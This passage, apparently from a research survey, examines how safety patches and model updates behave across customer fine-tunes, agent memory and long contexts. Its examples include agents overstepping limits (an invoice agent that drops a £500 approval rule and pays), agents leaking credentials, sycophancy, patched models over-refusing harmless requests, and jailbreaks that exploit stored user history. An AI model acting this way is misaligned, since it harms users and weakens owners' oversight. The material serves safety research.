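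The grading is a bigger worry. Three language models graded each answer, and the majority grade was used. All three agreed on 22.4% of about 276,000 answers, while choosing between the two possible grades at random with equal probability would have produced agreement 25% of the time. A fourth model, used as a check, matched the majority on 95% of a sample of knowledge questions and 79% of answers from HarmBench, a standard safety test, but on only 52.5% from one cybersecurity benchmark.

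The mean safety gain on the Llama models was 8.5 points by majority vote of the judges. It was 12.1 points with the Qwen judge alone and −0.1 with either the Llama or the Gemma judge alone, though the single-judge figures leave out two of the eight models. It is therefore hard to say how much safer the patch made these models, or even whether it did.

Wang's absolute rates are also uncertain. The main judge put the average attack success rate of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models at about 43%. A second judge, grading a sample of 2,400 answers, counted only 80 successful attacks, or 3.3%. The adapter helped according to both judges.

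The three Llama models that got worse fell by 1.1 to 2.0 points, which could be due to chance. Based on the test set sizes, the 95% margin on one model's change in overall score is about two points, if the answers before and after the patch vary independently. But Aegis gained 6.5 points while code-instruct lost 2.0, and that 8.5-point gap is well outside the margin of about three points for a difference between two models. Sampling noise therefore can't explain why the patch's measured effect varied so much, though part of the variation could still come from a judge that scores one model's style less accurately than another's.

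Vikhr's fall also went away when Han and Takahashi changed how they computed v. They had originally subtracted the average activations for harmless benchmark prompts, many of which sound dangerous. When they used ordinary instructions instead, Vikhr's overall change went from −1.8 to +0.5 points. For hh_harmful, the overall gain rose from 0.2 to 2.8 points, but the safety gain shrank from 4.6 to 1.6. A provider that finds a bad result in one deployment may therefore be able to fix it by redesigning the patch, though the new patch may improve safety less.

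The researchers also compared their patch with two earlier methods on the eight Llama models. SafetyLock adjusts the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. RESTA takes the difference between an aligned model and a copy that has lost its safety training, and adds it to the fine-tune's weights.

| Method | Safety | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
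| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

SafetyLock and RESTA look the same on safety, but SafetyLock made the models refuse many more harmless requests, while RESTA made them refuse slightly fewer. Each method used one fixed strength for all eight models, so the comparison might change at other strengths.

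### A patch trained on many fine-tuned states

RESTA did much worse in a harder test. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, studied a provider that fine-tunes models for its customers and applies a safety patch before putting them into service. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three collections of harmful examples, to represent malicious customers, and then measured the share of safe answers to harmful requests:

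| Method | 100 examples | 500 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 18% | 10% | 11% |
| RESTA | 99% | 15% | 8% |
| EnchTable | 100% | 16% | 10% |
| TRACE | 100% | 100% | 100% |

RESTA's effects were +81, +5 and −3 points. The three fine-tunes started from similar rates, with plenty of room to improve, so floors and ceilings can't explain the gap. Chance could explain the −3, but not the gap. This is strong evidence that one patch can have very different effects on fine-tunes of the same base model, which the imaginary test of deployments A and C was too small to show. The collections differ in both content and size, so it's unclear from this experiment which difference made the patch ineffective.

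*EnchTable* (2025) makes the patch stronger for customers who need it, but this hardly helped in Li's test. The method scales the patch to match the size of the customer's change and reduces it where the patch and the change interfere most.

Using a single higher strength for everyone is no better, because a strength that makes a malicious customer's model safer can ruin an honest customer's model. Li and colleagues gradually increased RESTA's strength on two fine-tunes, one trained on the 500 harmful examples and one on summarizing conversations. The first model's safety rate rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but the second model's summarization score fell from 50.4 to 6.3.

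TRACE keeps the strength fixed and changes how the provider trains the patch. The training alternates between two phases:

- **Phase A** imitates a customer. With the patch switched off, the model takes a small training step on a mixture of harmful examples and ordinary tasks, which moves its weights a little further from the base.
- **Phase B** trains the patch. The model's weights stay frozen and the patch is switched on. The training adjusts only the patch, so that the model refuses harmful requests and still does the ordinary tasks.

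Then Phase A continues from where it left off. If θₜ stands for the model's weights after step t and φₜ for the patch, the two phases are

A: θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L(θₜ₋₁)

B: φₜ = φₜ₋₁ − η′∇L(θₜ + φₜ₋₁)

L measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones in that phase, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the weights being trained, and η and η′ set the size of each step. Because θₜ keeps changing, the patch has to work on a series of altered models. The provider trains the patch once for each base model, which took about 21 minutes in Li's setup, and can then add it to any customer's fine-tune in less than half a second.

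The alternation was essential. On one measure, unpatched fine-tunes gave safe answers 9.6% of the time. The rate was 16.0% with a patch trained only on the base model, 9.0% with one trained only on the final state from Phase A, and 100% with the full method. A provider that develops and tests a patch only on its own model could therefore release one that does very little for its customers' fine-tunes.

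Ordinary tasks were just as important. When the researchers left them out of either phase, the patch made the model repeat the same tokens over and over. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.3% to 24.7%, about what random guessing would score. With the full method, the score was 68.0%.

TRACE also worked when customers mixed harmful examples with ordinary ones. Safety rates were at least 94% on Llama and Qwen models, and task scores stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched fine-tunes. When the researchers lengthened the harmful fine-tuning from 5 to 30 passes through the data, the lowest safety rate was 98.7%. Using the TRACE patch in RESTA's procedure gave the two test customers a safety rate of 97.8% and a summarization score of 46.3. Most of RESTA's trouble seems to have come from the old patch rather than the rule for adding it.

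The 100% figures come from StrongREJECT, a set of plainly harmful requests. It doesn't include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer, so a deployment could score 100% and still turn away many legitimate customers. Such over-refusal is a real possibility because Phase B trains the patch to give one fixed refusal to every harmful prompt. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to restore the base model's judgment on ambiguous requests.

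The starting rates are uncertain too. After fine-tuning on the 500 harmful examples, the main judge rated at most 10% of the answers as safe. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, found that the model refused 58% of the requests before the patch and 96% after it. That is still a large improvement, but much smaller than the one based on the main judge's ratings.

Li's team tested only two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and did not vary the learning rate of the harmful fine-tuning. Their simulated customer also trained on harmful data from BeaverTails. Ji and colleagues made both BeaverTails and the 1,000-example test collection, which may have made the hardest test for RESTA somewhat easier for TRACE. It is still unknown whether the patch works equally well on fine-tunes that are very different from the simulated ones.

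### Patches that leave the weights alone

A prefix patch adds vectors to the model's input, so it doesn't add a second weight change to the customer's fine-tune. Before a model processes text, it turns each token into a vector. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) puts 50 extra vectors in front of these. Training sets their values, which need not correspond to real words. For Llama-2-7B, the patch is about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size. A customer can remove it at any time.

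The provider needs a safer reference model to train the patch. The patched model first learns to imitate the reference model's answers, and then to prefer them to the unpatched model's answers. Arif and colleagues tested this on prompts that tend to draw toxic replies, with 25 replies to each. The share of prompts with at least one toxic reply fell from 99.2% to 12.5% for Llama-2-7B, from 98.3% to 45.8% for Llama-3-8B, and from 96.7% to 12.5% for Aya-23-8B. Each model had its own patch, so these results show how the training method's effect varies between base models and don't measure how the effect of a single update varies.

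The same is true of the paper's claim that the method suits mixed fleets, which contain models of different sizes and families. One reference model can supply training examples for all of them. Arif's team got comparable results when they used a safe version of Aya to train patches for both Llama models. But every base model still needs its own patch.

The important test for a fleet of fine-tunes is whether a prefix trained on the base model works unchanged on customers' versions. Arif and colleagues did not report such a test. The patch adds nothing to the weights, but its extra vectors pass through all the layers that a customer has altered, so its effect still depends on u. The results for TRACE's base-only variant are a reason for caution, although that variant used an adapter and the fine-tunes were deliberately harmful.

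Prefix patches can also interfere with each other. On Llama-2-7B, a patch against toxicity cut the toxic rate from 100% to 43%, but averaging it with a patch against gender bias brought the rate back to 100%. Keeping the toxicity patch and placing a second one after it, trained on examples of both problems, gave a rate of 83%. Training a single patch on the two problems in turn gave the best compromise, with much less gender bias and a toxic rate of 58%. With that approach, the provider has to retrain and redistribute the patch every time it adds a fix.

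## How do memory and context change what an update does?

Even without fine-tuning, deployments of the same model can come to differ greatly because each one's memory fills with different text. The same update can then have different effects on two deployments with identical weights. Most experiments on memory hold the weights fixed and measure how the rate of unsafe outputs changes with the stored text. They show that memory changes how a deployment behaves, but not whether it changes the effect of an update. Testing that requires measuring the rate in at least four conditions: the old and the new model, each with and without the stored text.

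### How stored text changes a trained behavior

Harmless text that builds up in an assistant's memory during earlier tasks can lead to unsafe behavior in a later one, even without an attacker. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls this temporal memory contamination and gives the example of an assistant at a medical practice that has stored notes about one diabetic patient's treatment and her family's heart problems. When another diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant finds those notes and copies details from them into its reply.

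Memory search makes such mix-ups likely. The software typically converts the question and each stored note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then retrieves the notes closest to the question. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a close match can still be wrong to use because it is private, outdated or about something else.

Summaries can add errors of their own. In another of Al-Tawaha's cases, an assistant read that one employee would get £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. Its memory condensed this into a range for European staff, and when a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. Notes also tend to apply more broadly than the instructions they record. *The Memory Trap* (2026) rated how broadly an instruction applied in its original conversation and in the note an agent later wrote about it, and 75%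 of the notes were at least two levels broader. In *SEABench* (2026), which tests agents that modify themselves, 89 of 240 cases involving memory ended in a safety failure, often because the agent had dropped the information about when or where a note applied.

Sheer volume matters too. A model uses attention to weigh the parts of its context. It gives each part a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, so extra text competes with whatever was there before. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, describe this competition with a one-layer model. In a simplified version, a safety rule has a score of a and competes with k other passages that each have a score of 0. The rule's share of the attention is

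share = eᵃ / (eᵃ + k)

Now imagine a patch that raises the rule's score from 2 to 3 in every deployment:

| Competing passages | Share before | Share after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 95% | +7 points |
| 8 | 48% | 72% | +24 points |
| 100 | 7% | 17% | +10 points |
| 500 | 1.5% | 3.9% | +2 points |

The patch changes the score by the same amount each time, but it helps most when the context is moderately long. Real models have many layers and don't follow this formula exactly. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded agents' prompts with up to 200,000 tokens and found that, at the same lengths, refusals became more common in some models and less common in others.

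In long sessions, a rule can disappear from the context. When the context fills up, many harnesses have a model replace it with a summary, a step called compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this deletion from dilution, in which the rule is still there but has less influence. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to keep the safety rules when compressing contexts. About 53% of the rules remained after one round and 10% after five. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to touch far more often than descriptions of what to build. A safety fix sent as a message in the conversation may therefore last through a short session but disappear during a long one. Putting the fix in the system prompt is safer, provided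 the harness resends the full prompt with every request.

Stored text can also make a risky routine look normal. Al-Tawaha's team describes a developer who asks an agent for a script to check that a service is running. The agent saves a note on how to do it. When the developer asks for the check again in a later session, the agent follows its note and exposes login credentials. By then its memory is full of routine work on settings and services, so handling credentials no longer stands out.

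Finally, a user's history can make a harmful request seem legitimate. Guo, Guo and colleagues call this intent legitimation in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026). In their example, a user named Audrey, who likes hiking, makes a harmful request about starting a fire. The agent retrieves her hiking memories, mistakes the request for a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions. On a standard set of harmful requests, Audrey's memories raised the attack success rate from 1.4% to 5.8%.

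### Fixed probes and a growing memory

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tried to study contamination by running an agent for months and counting its mistakes. They used 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations accumulated over time both with and without memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive as the company got into trouble.

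The researchers therefore kept the questions fixed and varied only the memory. At each checkpoint, they reset the agent and replayed the first ℓ interactions to build up its memory. They then took a snapshot and ran the same 40 test requests, or probes, against it. The snapshot was read-only, so a probe could not alter the memory for the next one. The model also answered every probe without memory, and a violation counted as memory-induced only if

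- a judge model rated the answer with memory as unsafe;
- it rated the answer without memory as safe;
- the unsafe content matched something in the retrieved notes.

The violation rate q(ℓ) is the share of probes that meet all three conditions. The team measured it every 200 interactions for eight memory designs, in a simulated medical practice, a simulated university registrar's office and Enron mailboxes.

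For most designs, the rate rose as the memory grew. In the two simulated offices, it reached roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for designs that search widely through old notes. It stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2, for a design that returns only the most recent items. Rates were lower on the Enron data, but the trend and the ranking of the designs were similar.

These rates are higher than those to expect in ordinary use, because the researchers chose many of the probes after at least one memory design had failed on them in a pilot run. A random sample of harmless requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The judge also labeled too many answers as violations. When a person checked 855 pairs of answers, the judge had labeled 161 as memory-induced violations, and the person agreed with 81. For the registrar's office, fewer than a third of these labels were right.

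Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such errors raise the whole curve without creating an upward trend. This is plausible for most of the errors, but perhaps not all. In 26 of the 159 disagreements, the judge mistook a person's own data for someone else's. An assistant with more stored records has more chances to retrieve such data, so these false alarms could become more common as memory grows.

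The order of the interactions mattered less than their content. Most of the upward trend remained when the team shuffled the history in blocks of 50, and even after a complete shuffle, several designs still got worse as memory grew. But the rate fell substantially for a design that organizes its notes as a tree, so order matters for some systems.

The paper links the differences between designs to wide searches and heavy use of summaries. The evidence is better for wide searches. One of the designs that got much worse retrieves only original text and ranks it purely by similarity, so the problem can occur without summaries. The paper also uses Generative Agents as an example of a design that often returns summaries, but that design's summarization score, based on its own retrieval logs, was only 0.15 out of 1.

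A memory-induced violation requires an unsuitable note, so software can check for one before the model answers. Al-Tawaha's monitor compares the people and attributes in the request with those in each retrieved note. It uses this comparison, along with details such as the notes' ages and similarity scores, to predict whether a violation will follow. If it predicts one, the system can remove the note, answer without memory or send the request for verification. The monitor caught 97.0% of the labeled violations in the medical practice and 98.4% in the registrar's office. However, the reported scores imply that only about 54% and 40% of its alarms, respectively, were correct, and it was trained on the judge's error-prone labels. In a deployment with many similar records, false alarms could remove much of the benefit of memory.

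### Harmful requests and agreement with the user

Guo and colleagues built PS-Bench to measure how ordinary personal memories affect refusals. They gave agents long chat histories for ten invented users, covering things like hobbies, work and plans, and sent them harmful requests from existing safety tests. Each agent retrieved three memories per request. A control agent got the same requests and general instructions but no personal information.

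| Model | Attack success without memory | With memory, across five memory systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

Every memory system made every model less safe on average. The relative increases ranged from 15.8% for GPT-4o-mini with one system to 243.7% for DeepSeek with another.

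The subject of the memories also mattered. The researchers added harmless conversations about a single theme, such as depression, loneliness or money problems, and left the harmful requests unchanged. With GPT-4o and one memory system, attack success rose mainly for requests related to the added theme and stayed stable or fell for others. A safety patch tested on users with generic histories could therefore fail for users whose memories make a particular kind of request look reasonable.

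PS-Bench also complicates the advice to avoid summaries. Mem0, which stores relatively abstract memories, had the smallest increase in attack success for four of the five models. Al-Tawaha et al. linked summaries to more violations, but they mostly studied leaked or outdated information. A vague note may make a model less likely to accept a harmful request but still lead it to state something false about a user. No single memory design is likely to be safest against both problems.

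Sycophancy also increases with memory. Zhang and colleagues tested six models on 200 questions from *PersistBench* (2026) whose answers should not depend on the user's stored beliefs. They used three memory systems and OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's computer, keeps notes in files and can operate other software. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure.

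According to the paper's text, the average failure rate rose from 19.3% without memory to between 37.5% and 44.9% with it. Averaging the figures for individual models gives a slightly higher range, from 39.8% to 45.1%. The increase varied widely between models. With OpenClaw's memory, the failure rate rose from 30.5% to 88.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 2.5% to 8.5% for GPT-5.1.

In PersistBench's control test, five models failed about 30% of the time on average without memory. The judge was given the user's beliefs even when the model was not, so it may have counted some accidental agreement as sycophancy. This would make memory's contribution look smaller than it is.

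All of these comparisons keep the model fixed and change its memory, so they are good evidence that deployments with identical weights can behave differently.

### Replacing the model when the memory stays

Some of the same experiments included several models, so it is possible to work out what replacing one with another would do at different levels of memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran 20 developer tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 on two agent platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, testing seven of the possible model-platform combinations. Each task involved a saved note that could lead the agent to expose login credentials. The researchers surrounded the note with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of routine developer conversations. The fake credentials were unique strings, so software could detect any leak without a judge.

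Leaks became more common with more memory in all seven combinations, and no agent ever flagged the unsafe behavior. Haiku's rate rose the most and Opus's the least. The effect of replacing Haiku with Opus is Opus's rate minus Haiku's, so between short and long memory it changes by

Opus's increase − Haiku's increase

Switching from Haiku to Opus prevents more leaks in an agent with a long memory than in a new one. A customer who replaced Opus with Haiku to save money would therefore see fewer additional leaks in a test on a new agent than after weeks of use.

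The platform may matter too. GPT-5.4's leak rate leveled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw. If each task ran once, these rates correspond to 2 and 6 leaks in 20 tasks, too few to rule out chance.

PS-Bench shows how memory can hide a safety improvement. Without memory, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o lowers attack success by 8.6 points. With A-Mem, one of the five memory systems, the reduction is 5.2 points. With the other four, the change is between −0.7 and +0.9 points. Zhang and colleagues list 750 requests for the benchmark. If Guo's comparison used the same number, the 95% margin on the difference between two such effects is about 6 points, so chance probably doesn't explain why almost the whole improvement disappears with four of the systems.

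Zhang's results contain an even clearer case. This table shows the change in failure rates, in percentage points, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaces GPT-4o-mini:

| Memory | Sycophancy | Unsafe tool settings | Jailbreaks through memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5.5 | −25.7 | −2.5 |
| A-Mem | +6.5 | +8.6 | −9.5 |
| Mem0 | +2.5 | +8.5 | −8.1 |
| MemOS | +7.0 | +2.9 | −11.2 |
| OpenClaw | +8.5 | +14.2 | +5.2 |

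The tool test checks whether a user's habits, such as impatience, lead the agent to weaken settings like validation or logging in unrelated professional work. In the jailbreak test, a malicious user first tells the agent about an innocent-sounding project or role, then makes a harmful request that seems to fit it.

Sonnet is the safer model on all three tests without memory, but the less safe one on all three with OpenClaw's memory. On the jailbreak test, switching to Sonnet improves safety with three memory systems, including A-Mem, and reduces it with OpenClaw. The difference between the effects with A-Mem and OpenClaw is far too large to be chance. A customer who compared the models without memory could choose the one that is less safe in its own deployment.

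The OpenClaw results best isolate the effect of changing the model, because both models used the same fixed memory files, which the researchers wrote. The other systems wrote and organized their own memories, so the notes may have changed along with the model.

GPT-4o-mini and Sonnet are only one of 15 pairs, and others may show less of a reversal. Each sycophancy change is also within its margin of error. The tool results have a bigger problem, because the paper's introduction gives an average failure rate of 5.1% without memory, while its detailed results average 38.6%. If 5.1% is right, the switch can't have lowered the memory-free failure rate by close to 25.7 points.

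In one test in *The Memory Trap*, models with notes from their own earlier sessions took unsafe actions at rates ranging from about 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.05 for Claude Fable 5. Fable may have written safer notes, made better use of them, or both. The comparison doesn't cover a customer upgrading an existing agent, where Fable would read Sonnet's notes. The new model may also fail to find or use facts that the old one stored, so *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends testing it on the old memory first.

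All these replacements involve different models with different training. They show that changing the model can have uneven effects across memories, but a small safety patch might not behave the same way.

### One repair in two contexts

*When Context Changes* tests a much smaller intervention. Guo, Fang and colleagues studied conversations in which a fact changes, such as when a user switches from a gluten-free diet to a Mediterranean one. Models, including leading ones, sometimes answer with the old value even though the new one is in the context. On warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18 of 40. Both were right in all 40 cases when given the final state directly.

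The repair experiment used Pythia-160M, a very small open-weight model. The model gave the old value in 129 of 144 trials, and the researchers matched 121 of these failures with similar conversations that had no conflicting change. As a model reads, it computes a vector for each token called a key, which it uses to determine how much attention later tokens give that token. To repair the model's internal record of the change, the researchers replaced the new value's key with the one from a matching conversation that the model had answered correctly.

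The same repair worked very differently depending on when the question came:

| What they replaced | Failures fixed when the question came at once | Failures fixed after further turns |
|---|---|---|
| The key | 93% | 9% |
| The query (the vector matched against keys) | 77% | 6% |

The further turns included another mention of the old value. Control runs in which the researchers left the model unchanged fixed no failures.

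The failures seem to come from how the model processes the later text. In 39 of the 121 failures, it already favored the old value immediately after the change. In the other 82, it did so only after reading more. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state gave the correct value an average probability of 0.81 just after the change and 0.35 at the final question. With shuffled labels, the classifier could reach only about 0.22, so the information had become harder to recover but had not disappeared.

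Repeating an old value can cause errors in a larger model too. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, moving a mention of the old value closer to the question raised the rate of wrong answers that used it from 14.8% to 36.7%, even though the text clearly described the value as past. GPT-4o made no such errors wherever the mention was placed in the test.

The repair experiment is direct evidence that an identical intervention can succeed in one context and fail in another. The failures and the repair were the same in both contexts, and the gap in success is much too large for chance. However, the repair needs a correctly answered version of each conversation, so no provider could ship it as a patch. Larger models made too few errors for the same analysis. Pythia-1.4B, for example, gave the old value in only 1 of 144 trials.

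### Safety training in different contexts

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a real safety update. Earlier work had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code can become harmful in unrelated conversations, where it may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Dubiński's team trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then tried to correct it with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. They asked the corrected model eight general questions, with and without a system prompt requiring it to format its answer as Python code.

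Without the coding prompt, the largest correction nearly eliminated harmful answers. With the prompt, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. This is still low. If the figures combine all three training runs, it amounts to about ten harmful answers out of 2,400 with the prompt, compared with one without it.

The contrast was much stronger when the researchers mixed the harmless examples into the original training. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time under the standard test but 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. A provider that checked this model only in plain conversation would think it was safe, while customers with coding tools built on it could regularly see harmful answers.

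Another method, inoculation prompting, made the problem worse in some contexts. Developers add an instruction during training that gives the model an excuse for bad behavior, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. Dubiński and colleagues used training data that led GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler in 31% of answers to a question about its name, when the question came in a particular format. They repeated the training with a system prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, seven of the ten models trained this way called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. When the researchers put the training prompt back, the nine models in which the method had initially worked did so nearly 100% of the time on average. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the behavior back.

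Long documents can also change how well a safety update works. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both were safe in every case where a harmful request appeared directly in a long text, but they were less reliable when they had to piece the request together from fragments. On a separate test, they refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless requests, compared with 1.6% for the original model.

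None of these experiments varied the memory that a deployment builds up through use. No published study appears to have applied one safety patch to copies of a model that differ only in their stored memories and measured each copy before and after. *Safin-1* (2026) comes closest in its training method. It trains a separate safety component to give the same answers with different amounts of earlier text in memory, so that the component keeps working as the memory changes, and trains an ordinary LoRA adapter on the same data for comparison. A design like this could show how memory changes an update's effect if testers reported each component's effect separately for short and long memories.

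In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that user memory made the effects worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. The same update may therefore have affected users with different histories differently, although OpenAI published no figures comparing them.

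The company later trained ChatGPT to notice danger signs that build up over time. It also added short safety notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives these improvements in the rate of safe responses:

| Type of risk | Within one long conversation | Across several conversations |
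|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

The update seems to have helped more with self-harm in one setting and more with harm to others in the other. But the two settings may not have tested the same change, because the safety notes were designed for use across conversations. OpenAI also doesn't give the starting rates, which makes the improvements hard to compare. For example, if safe responses rose from 40% to 60% in one group and from 75% to 87% in another, the improvements would be 50% and 16%, yet the update would have removed a third of the unsafe responses in the first group and nearly half in the second.

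## What happens when an agent keeps its saved state through an update?

When a provider updates a model, the weights change, but an agent's notes, summaries, saved procedures and settings usually stay. The new model then works from text that the old one wrote. Rebuilding months of memory after every update can be expensive, and *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* adds that the original conversations may no longer exist. The new model also starts to rewrite the saved text, so an update can keep changing a deployment long after the update is released.

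### One agent through an update and a rollback

For example, a small company might use an agent to pay supplier invoices. On Monday the provider replaces the agent's model, and on Friday it brings the old model back after other customers complain.

| Day | Model | Saved state | A £2,000 invoice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, before the update | Old | A note to ask the owner before paying more than £500 | The agent asks |
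| Monday, after the update | New | The same note | The agent asks |
| Wednesday | New | The model has shortened its notes, dropped the limit and saved a procedure for paying regular suppliers | The agent pays |
| Friday, after the rollback | Old | Wednesday's notes and procedure | The agent pays |

If θ stands for the weights and M for the saved state, the agent has gone through these combinations:

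(θ_old, M₀) → (θ_new, M₀) → (θ_new, M₁) → (θ_old, M₁)

The rollback restored the old weights but left M₁ in place. A test on Monday would have compared the two models with M₀ and found no difference. The old model had never run with M₁ before Friday, so nobody could have tested that combination on this agent.

The company could also restore Monday's copy of the notes. This would bring back the £500 limit but lose every correct change made since then, such as a supplier's new bank details, and it would not return the £2,000. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, distinguishes between reverting stored information, reversing a half-finished task and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. It calls rollback "the rarest capability" in this field.

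Deleting only the bad procedure may not be enough either, because the agent may have copied parts of it into other notes. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems after an original record had been deleted, corrected or made obsolete by a software change. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained available to the agent. The paper's own method first withdraws everything that came from the bad record, then rebuilds what it can from valid material. This guarantees that no affected item stays in use if the system has a complete record of which items came from which. But the method also loses memory, and in tests with software tools it restored only 22% to 45% of the items it could try to repair, depending on the type of change.

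An agent in the middle of a long session has the same problem with its current context. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting Without Restarting* that deleting a stored record left the agent just as likely to reveal the record's content, because the session's summaries and plans still contained it. When they removed the information from the original text, agents in 80% of test runs still acted on a preference that the user had withdrawn. The agents never quoted the preference, so a search for the forbidden words would have found nothing. Deleted information can also return to memory if the agent reconstructs it from a summary and saves it again, so *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) measures reconstruction, writing back and later recall separately.

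Yao's team instead restores a copy of the agent from just before the unwanted information arrived and replays the later steps without it. If the information arrived at step τ of a session with T steps, the replay takes

T − τ + 1 steps

If an agent has run 200 steps, removing information that arrived at step 150 means rerunning the last 51. The agent then reaches exactly the state it would have reached without that information, if the model's outputs are deterministic, the system can reproduce the other inputs, and the agent has done nothing irreversible since step 150.

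The invoice agent fails the last condition because it has already paid. Its bad notes also came from the new model rather than from a single input, so a replay would have to rerun everything since Monday on the old model. Even then, the owner's messages from those days would be replies to what the new model wrote.

### Facts lost after a change of model

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) measures what a new model does to an inherited memory. Its benchmark, AgingBench, simulates an assistant over 50 sessions. The user states all the test facts, such as a favorite cosmetics brand, in the first eight sessions, and later sessions add similar facts about other people. At session 30, the researchers replaced the model that maintains the memory and kept the one that answers questions. They also ran the same sessions without the replacement.

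The maintenance loss is the share of facts in memory at session 8 that are still there at session 50 in the run without the replacement, minus the same share in the run with it. Software checks whether each fact is present, so the result does not depend on a judge model.

The published table labels each column with the model that built the memory, which is easy to mistake for the model that took over. The appendix explains that the replacement was the other model of the same family. It names the pair only for GPT, but the study included just two Claude models. This table gives the losses in percentage points, with negative numbers where the replacement saved facts:

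| Memory design | GPT-4o-mini to GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna to GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 to 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook that the model edits | −21 | +18 | −1 | 0 |
| Running summary | −3 | +24 | +22 | −5 |
| Latest session in full, summary of the rest | +7 | −1 | +64 | −4 |
| Seven designs that retrieve stored passages or items | −1 to 0 | 0 to +1 | 0 to +2 | 0 to +3 |

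After the switch from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5, the notebook's results barely changed, while the third design lost 64 points. The models, conversations and timing were the same, so this is good evidence that an update can unevenly affect deployments that differ only in how they manage memory.

Zhu and colleagues report how much results varied between simulated histories for the GPT models. That variation implies a 95% interval of about 6 to 36 points for the notebook's 21-point gain and about −1 to 49 points for the running summary's 24-point loss, so that loss could be due to chance. The 64-point loss comes from 12 histories. Even if they varied as much as the most variable GPT result, the interval would be about 32 to 96 points.

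The near-zero losses for retrieval show less than they seem to. The simplest of these designs stores the original text without using a model, so replacing the model cannot affect what is stored. The others had already stored the test facts by session 30, and most of them rarely rewrite old items. The experiment doesn't show how well the new model would have stored new facts. An agent can also keep a fact without being able to use it. With the simplest design, GPT-6 Luna's accuracy on the test facts fell by 37 points between sessions 8 and 50, although every fact was still in storage.

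### Why a stronger model can lose more

Haiku 5.5 answered 97% of the questions about the test facts correctly when it could read all 50 sessions, but only 8% when it relied on the memory it had written under the third design. By session 50, that memory had lost 88% of the facts, compared with 30% when Haiku 4.5 maintained it. A customer who moved from 4.5 to 5.5 would therefore get a model that is better at using a long history but, with this design, worse at maintaining its memory.

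One likely reason is the word limit. Both summarizing designs limit a summary to about 2% of the length of the history it covers. If the model exceeds the limit by more than 10%, the software prompts it to try again, and if the second attempt is also too long, it cuts off the end. A model that includes more detail can therefore lose more facts.

Zhu's team traces one such loss in a running summary by GPT-6 Luna. In session 4, the user mentioned a favorite cosmetics brand, VelvetEssence. The brand appeared 40% of the way through the summary at session 8 and 93% of the way through by session 30. Each of the next five summaries exceeded the word limit, so the software cut between 159 and 630 words from the end of each. By session 35, the summary no longer mentioned VelvetEssence. The paper does not trace Haiku's 64-point loss this way, so the word limit is only a plausible explanation for it.

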